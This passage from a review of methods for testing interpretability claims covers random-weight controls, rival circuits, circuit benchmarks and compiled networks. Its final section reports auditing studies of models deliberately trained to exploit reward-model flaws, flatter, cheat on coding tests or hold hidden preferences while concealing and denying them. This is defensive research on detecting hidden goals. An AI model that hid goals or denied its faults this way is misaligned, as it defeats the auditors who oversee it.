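Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Jason Gross and others had introduced this approach in 2024, using a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

A researcher can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding the network by running it on every input, which for S₅ means 14,400 pairs. Understanding the network should make a similar guarantee possible with less computation, just as knowing that a pattern is symmetrical makes it possible to check only half of it. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) divide such a proof into an argument that a certain computation gives a valid bound for any weights and a record of running that computation on a particular network. The record makes up most of the proof's length, so a faster computation gives a more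 *compact* proof.

Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the best wrong answer's in this network, and the most that lead could change in the real network. If the lead is 4 and the possible change is at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If the possible change is 5, the input does not count towards the proved accuracy, even if the real network gets it right. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible change.

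A false explanation cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy. It weakens the bound because it makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one. An incomplete explanation leaves more to check. Under the new explanation, all inputs to the idealised network are equivalent, so one run is enough to find the lead.

The table gives the averages for 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Proved accuracy | Time |
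|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The bound averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from their account in one of two ways. The bound averaged 91.7% for the other 55. All 100 networks had the neuron properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the difference.

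The 0% bound does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They regard proofs and interventions as complementary. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. Interventions in this case gave stronger evidence against an explanation than for it.

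### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has used small models to show how little researchers can fully explain. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Unlike models that researchers build to contain a known algorithm, these have no known algorithm to check an explanation against. The family that ARC has studied most takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

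For ARC, explaining why a model performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights rather than generalising from sample runs. The more practical of ARC's two tests for an estimate is whether its squared error is no higher than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the model with noise added to the weights.

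The stricter test, *surprise accounting*, measures in bits how much coincidence remains. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit to the total, and any accuracy that is still surprising given the explanation adds more. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training.

The simplest model has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and in each one the model computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation uses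 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing weights in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equalities in the other two. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training.

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and handles sequences of three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of this model's 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. It used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. This is what philosophers of biology call a how-possibly account. The hand-built network has 22 neurons, most of which ARC could not match to neurons in the trained one, and the analysis did not produce an adequate estimate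 of the trained model's accuracy.

Outside researchers have since described the behaviour of more of its neurons, partly by relying on patterns observed in sample runs. ARC's clearest progress has been on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling for wide networks with random weights. ARC hopes to build up from this result to trained networks, and its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC has launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve it. The announcement says good estimates for trained networks remain challenging "even for tiny models". One ARC researcher writes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure.

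ARC also wants a different kind of understanding than the other researchers in this section do. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, if an algorithm can use it to make estimates. A method could therefore pass ARC's practical test even if nobody could state a hypothesis about what the network does.

### Whether small models resemble large ones

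A common objection is that success on such tasks may not carry over to language models. Modular addition has a complete mathematical description, and a small network can devote all its weights to it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that larger models use more and larger circuits on harder problems, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that favours trying to understand networks completely, argues that rigorous work on small models may reveal recurring patterns that make the next larger models easier to understand. It cites progress on small language models trained to have few connections. A commenter objected that large models absorb more detail about the world than any person could take in. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

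ARC makes a different argument for starting small. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully must at least be able to understand a network that does only one of these tasks. This is a good reason to doubt claims of full understanding, but it does not show that methods developed on small models will scale. Small networks are not always easier to analyse either, since ARC's method for random networks works best when the networks are wide.

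The objection applies much more strongly to positive findings than to failures of the methods. Changing how attention worked was enough to switch networks from one algorithm to another even on a single task, so a mechanism found in a small model is at most a hypothesis about a large one. But if an intervention test gives encouraging results for a false explanation of a network with one hidden layer, researchers have little reason to rely on the same test in a model with billions of parameters.

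## Controls: random networks, rival circuits and error rates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted what the photographs showed. The analysis tested each of the many small volumes in the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, pure noise passes one test in 20 on average, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

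*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without a correction, some patterns passed the 5% threshold. A probe trained on the activations also classified the sentences better than chance.

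A statistical correction should remove chance correlations, but it cannot remove a probe's success if the probe has found something real. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so a classifier can learn that the vectors for "awful" and "dull" go with bad reviews. That information comes entirely from the words. Comparing the probe with random guessing therefore tests the wrong thing. Researchers need a *null model*, a comparison case in which the claimed mechanism is absent.

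### A test against random weights

The paper proposes running the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none of them matches the trained network. If one does, p is 0.095 and the result is not significant at the 5% level.

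The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and their margin over the copies was much smaller than their margin over the usual baseline. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a small language model's activations on its name. The random copies for this task kept the trained word vectors, which already carry some information about location. The final layers of the trained model still clearly beat the copies, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what those vectors contain.

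BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and with only 20 copies, one that matches BERT by chance is enough to make a layer's result non-significant. Testing all twelve layers also makes false positives more likely. A Bonferroni correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which p can reach only with at least 239 random copies.

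Different null models also test different things. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the other weights tests whether the later layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted any labels.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Julius Adebayo and others published the random-weight test of saliency maps in 2018. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers but kept each matrix's mean and variance. A second did the same but kept the trained word vectors, and a third was the model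 before training. As a control that ought to fail, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so repeated words got different vectors.

Each SAE was scored on a sample of 100 of its directions. For each direction, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote a description. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the direction. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers where such scores separated trained networks from random ones.

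These results count against the score more than against SAEs. If a direction in a random network responds only to the word "Tuesday", a description of it can be accurate but describe only the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate a direction. Directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but still to only one or a few in the random models.

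In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each direction is active, and its decoder holds the directions. The team froze one or the other at random values. In a looser baseline, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

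On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the looser baseline came close to an ordinary SAE. It explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for the SAE. In a fact-editing test, researchers replace some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The looser baseline scored up to 0.78, and the ordinary SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74.

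A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with an entirely different, learned direction, so the looser baseline is far from random. With a fully frozen decoder, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

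The frozen decoder did as well as the ordinary SAE on a test that finds the single direction that best predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. At one setting both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The SAE had 73,728 directions, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match a concept by luck. Testing many volumes of brain caused the same problem in the salmon study.

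Researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of all the features, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, which a reconstruction score alone would not reveal.

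### When several explanations fit

A random network exposes a method that finds mechanisms where there are none. It is less useful when a trained network does have a mechanism and several incompatible descriptions of it fit the evidence. In statistics, a model with parameters θ is *identifiable* if

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′,

which means that different parameters always predict different data. If two sets of parameters predict the same data, no amount of data can decide between them.

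*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adapts this definition to explanations of networks. The researcher chooses a set of candidate explanations and a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs when a certain head is ablated. The error of a candidate e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

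The paper's example is a network that receives a 0 or a 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose researchers test the circuits {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit only by setting everything outside the circuit to 0 and checking the network's output. The first three all give the correct output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest of these leaves {A} and {B}, and since the two parts are interchangeable, researchers have no reasonable basis for choosing between them.

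Further interventions can distinguish the rival circuits. If researchers set A to 1, the network always outputs 1. The circuit {B} omits A, so it predicts that the output will still equal the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. Similarly, setting B to 1 rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. Testing more interventions can never increase the number of circuits that predict every result correctly. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the rivals.

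Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 536 per circuit.

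The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, where the network gave the predicted answer on every interchange intervention.

The median number of rival circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had only one reading. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline was not significant beyond four functions.

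These counts probably overstate the problem for language models in two respects. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has very few chances to fail. Two circuits that differ by one connection also count as rivals, although a researcher might be happy with either. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why it would.

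They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit solves the problem, since this would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for needing one more neuron. One alternative is to require more of an explanation, such as a justification for what it leaves out. Another is to stop requiring a single explanation and judge each one by how well it helps predict and control the network. A researcher who does neither can still report the whole set of explanations that fit, instead of only the one the search returned.

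### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions distinguished the rivals in the two-part example because we knew which part of the network represented which variable. In a language model, researchers have to search for this match. They use an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. To intervene, they apply φ to the activations from two runs, copy the values of the coordinates that represent the variable from one run into the other, and convert back with φ⁻¹.

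*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map φ can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. The proof needs some fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that changing the activations can produce any output. A sufficiently complicated φ can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself and set the activations to values that produce the right output. In that case, researchers credit the network with computation that φ performs.

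This happens in practice as well as in theory. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the name task to language models with random weights, and their interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

The proof no longer applies if φ must be linear, so that it can rotate or stretch the activations but cannot compute much. A test with linear maps is therefore informative, but it relies on the assumption that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some features in other ways. Researchers can allow more complicated maps to capture those features, but they have no principled limit on how complicated the maps may be.

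*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a somewhat more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a feature does not show that the network lacks the real one, which it may encode nonlinearly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from an algorithm that correctly describes the network and works out which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to keep that description valid. This helps only after researchers have found a correct match.

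Sutter and colleagues also found that as a Pythia model trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests that researchers could learn more than the score alone tells them by fixing the map's complexity in advance and checking whether it fits the trained network better than a random network.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into five statistical tests. They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from a written program, so the right answer was known. The other four were circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models:

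- the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small
- a circuit in the same model for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an induction circuit in a small transformer
- a circuit in another small transformer that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

The table gives each test's null hypothesis, which is the statement that the data may lead researchers to reject.

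| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the data must | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. | not reject it | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's. | not reject it | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, over 90% of the time. | not reject it for any connection | Induction, Python |
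| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. | reject it | All four, but against random circuits of different sizes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size at most 90% of the time. | reject it | Induction, names, years |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests. This was a useful check on the tests, because a test that rejected a circuit known to be correct would be too strict.

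The name and year circuits failed all three strict tests, but each was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The other two circuits beat random circuits at 30% of the model's size. All four circuits passed an easier version of the partial necessity test, which drew its random circuits only from the rest of the network. Researchers had therefore found parts of the network that matter much more than average, but not exactly the parts that do the task. About half the connections in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

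Removing a circuit was a poor way to measure its quality. For the name and year tasks, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a text with different names or years did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the team set activations to zero, so the result depended on the ablation method.

In the first three tests, a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is not rejected, so a small or noisy experiment makes passing more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would fail to detect a real difference. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of errors, so a circuit that always scored very slightly below the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

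### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

The year circuit is an example of a real effect that led to too broad a claim. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for such cases. A claimed mechanism should still work when the wording changes in irrelevant ways, and it should have no effect on matched negatives, which are texts that look similar but should not trigger it. Intervening on it should not change other behaviour, and should work better than an equally large intervention that took little effort to find. In a pilot on a small model, testing only the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation.

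A matched negative for the four heads said to suppress a repeated name could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name repeats, so ablating the heads should hardly change the model's preference between "Mary" and "John". An easy comparison would be to ablate four other heads from the same layers.

Negative controls are more convincing if researchers choose them before seeing the results. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* divides the work into three stages. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on new networks. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in a different setting without adjusting anything.

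Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, with a mechanism involving parts of the network's state that do not vary with the input. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed the thresholds Bugaud had set in advance. Blind predictions from the surviving mechanism on 300 new networks had 97.8% precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) and 92.0% recall (the share of true cases found). The mechanism also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The rejections are good evidence that the thresholds were demanding. But the method applies to claims about populations of networks, and a claim about GPT-2 small concerns only one network. Few people can train 300 new copies of a large language model.

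Meeting a threshold set in advance is weak evidence if the result was bound to meet it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four such numerical thresholds for explaining a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation's outputs and weights had to match the network's to within small margins. Its predictions of the effects of patching and ablation each had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.

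The explanation passed three thresholds almost automatically, as McCann acknowledges. It was the trained network itself with its parts labelled, so the weights had to match. The formula for predicting the effects of interventions was mathematically equal to the quantity McCann then measured. Only the threshold for outputs was a real test, and the explanation missed it by a factor of 1.74.

The bars became informative when McCann applied the explanation to copies of the network from other training runs, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure suggested a new hypothesis, that separately trained networks represent similar information in coordinates that differ by a rotation. McCann tested it on nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. An SAE trained on one copy failed completely on another, but after a single rotation it worked almost as well as it had on the first.

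### Automated experimenters

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does interpretability research with little human help. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. A second turns them into experiments using a library of 32 methods. A third checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that actually ran, and that a supported conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes. If it does not, a fourth agent sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision. The cycle ends when the results hold up or the budget runs out.

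In one case study, the system looked for attention heads that separate facts from other people's beliefs. Setting one head in a Pythia model to zero lowered the model's accuracy about a person's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 and barely affected its general ability to predict text. Setting several other heads to zero lowered its accuracy about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised its accuracy about beliefs to 1.00. Effects in opposite directions are stronger evidence than either one alone, because general damage to the model would have lowered both scores.

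The cycle of revising and retesting a hypothesis increases the risk of accepting a false one. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing each time an agent revises and retests it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 50% after 14 attempts and about 92% after 50. Human researchers also try many analyses, but agents can try them much faster. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

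Checking a result once on another dataset or model reduces the risk of a false positive. But if a failed check leads to a revision and another check, the checks become part of the search. The remedies are the same as for human researchers: counting every attempt, correcting the significance threshold for that number, and keeping back some data that no agent sees until the hypothesis is final. Researchers could also measure the error rate directly by giving agents networks with random weights and counting how often they report a mechanism.

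## How interpretability benchmarks are built and scored

Running a method on random networks shows how often it reports a mechanism that isn't there. To test whether it can find a real mechanism, researchers need networks for which they know the right answer or can measure a proxy for it. Benchmarks provide such networks so that different teams can test their methods under the same conditions.

A benchmark has five parts. The target model is the network that the method analyses, and the task is what the network does during the analysis. The source of ground truth determines which answers count as right. The metric turns the method's answer into a score, and the baseline is the score a random or very simple method would get.

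The meaning of a benchmark score depends mostly on the ground truth. Faithfulness scores use the network's own behaviour under ablation as the ground truth, so a high score shows only that a method finds circuits that reproduce this behaviour well. Other benchmarks use a circuit that someone built into the network. A high score on these shows that the method can find circuits of that kind, but not that ordinary networks contain them.

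### Scoring a circuit

Mueller and colleagues built MIB around four tasks: the name task, sums with two-digit numbers, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The first two were already popular with researchers, and the team chose the other two because they were not. Four of the five models are ordinary language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1). The fifth is a small transformer that the team trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. The team left out pairings of model and task where the model does badly. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is little successful behaviour to explain.

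A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, and a team could report whichever size looks best. MIB therefore measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and uses the results to approximate two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) should be close to 0. If faithfulness, f, is 0.5 for every circuit smaller than half the network and 1.5 for every larger one, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits harmful components favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Values above 1 improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD.

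The table compares several methods by their CMD on GPT-2 small and by how well they recover the planted circuit in the fifth model. The recovery score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small, name task (0 is best) | Recovery of planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
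| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The last two methods improve the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps.

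Random circuits score 0.75 instead of 1 because MIB approximates the area under the faithfulness curve by drawing straight lines between measured points. Their faithfulness is near 0 even with half the connections, but the full network has a faithfulness of 1, so the line between those two points adds 0.25 to the area.

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two columns come from different networks, and only one has a planted circuit, so the disagreement does not prove that scoring by CMD rewards wrong circuits. But it is a reason not to assume that a method with a low CMD also finds the true connections.

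Integrated gradients over inputs did best overall. Its CMD on the name task was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four ordinary models, though it rose to 0.22 for Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions. Methods that select whole components did much worse, scoring 0.27 and 0.38 for GPT-2 small. This is partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so these circuits quickly reach the limit on connections.

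*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One entry, which averaged the importance scores of four methods, raised the best CPR for GPT-2 small on the name task from 2.30 to 2.43 and had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because if faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. One set performs well and the other resembles the model, so someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small does the task has to choose which set to study.

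The edge-selection method of Nikankin and colleagues had some of the best (lowest) CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly outperforms the others.

### Scoring the location of a variable

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a network stores a variable from a proposed algorithm. Entrants submit an alignment map and say which of its coordinates hold the variable. For most tasks, the score is the share of interchange interventions that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

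For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but replace its "carry" value with the one from 30 + 47, it answers 32 instead of 42. The network should also answer 32 when they make the same swap in its matching coordinates.

Distributed alignment search usually did best, as expected, since it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. It averaged 77% across layers at finding the position of the correct choice in Gemma-2's multiple-choice questions, compared with 63% for selecting entries of the activation vector and 51% for selecting SAE features. SAE features generally did no better than the vector's entries, which agrees with results from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models.

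For the carry variable, distributed alignment search scored 31% on Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level, and 54% on Llama-3.1. The models may store the carry in a form the method cannot find, or they may add without using a carry. The ground truth on this track is a hypothesis about the network, so a low score can mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis is false.

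High scores can also mislead. Swapping Gemma-2's entire activation vector produced the predicted answer letter 100% of the time in the best layer and 61% of the time on average across layers, although swapping the whole vector does not isolate any part of it. MIB also removes examples that the model gets wrong, so the scores do not measure how it makes mistakes.

The track also refined the account of the four heads that suppress repeated names. Earlier patching had shown that these heads send both the repeated name and its position. When Mueller and colleagues assigned each signal to whole heads, the best match had three heads carrying the position and the fourth carrying the name. Directions learned within the heads fit better, reducing the squared error from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name and from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position.

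In the competition, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. On a task about cities, one version raised the score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, and its continent from 75% to 84%. It did not improve the score for finding the carry in arithmetic. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear maps may learn the variable themselves, which Sutter and colleagues proved unrestricted maps can do. A simpler map did about as well as the more powerful one, which is weak evidence against this concern, but a test on networks with random weights would be much better evidence.

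### Building the answer into the network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which algorithm the model implements before they try to interpret it. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

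One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Researchers know which components compute this fraction, so they can check whether a method finds them.

Writing the programs is hard because RASP handles all positions in parallel and has no ordinary loops over a sequence. *TracrBench* (2024) used GPT-4 to write them, and its collection has 121 programs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Some use RASP very little. In one program that checks for prime numbers, an ordinary Python function does the checking, and Tracr would compile that function into a lookup table. A method's success in finding that table is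 weak evidence that it could find a longer computation.

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compressed the variables into fewer dimensions. For the fraction program, 6 dimensions worked as well as the original 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It apparently stored each token's destination as a single number instead of giving each destination its own dimension, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. The team regards tests on compiled networks as a minimum that a method should pass.

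Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped an activation in the known circuit and the matching one in the new network, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. Components outside the circuit could still affect the answer, so they also swapped those components' activations and penalised any change in output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for the name task.

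Testing against known answers showed a difference between methods that earlier comparisons had missed. When researchers judged them mainly against circuits found by hand, Conmy and colleagues' circuit-finding tool did about as well as an older method, subnetwork probing. In a test on 16 of the new networks, Conmy's tool was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen score from it would beat one from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

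Some of that advantage may come from how the team planted the circuits. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the team trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Gupta and colleagues also say that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, because setting components outside them to zero had an effect, although setting those components to their average did not. However, zero ablation is known to be unreliable.

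### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran an *auditing game*, in which teams had to discover what a model had been secretly trained to do. The model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired this goal. It was first trained on invented documents describing about 50 flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. It was then trained to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal the goal.

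Four teams investigated the model without knowing its concealed goal, and three found it. The successful teams had access to the weights and training data, and used SAEs, searches of the data and prompts meant to expose the goal. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The game showed that people could uncover a concealed goal, but it had too few teams, using too many tools at once, to show how much any one tool helped. People also can't play again once they know the answer.

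Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with similar tools found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another process combined the findings of many agents. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may not hold for other models.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours (such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests), two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to deny it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour in each run. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right.

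The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly to deny their faults. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

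The score depends on both the tool and the agent using it. In one model that cheated on programming tests, SAEs gave the agent a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a model sceptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while the best prompting tools reached 15.

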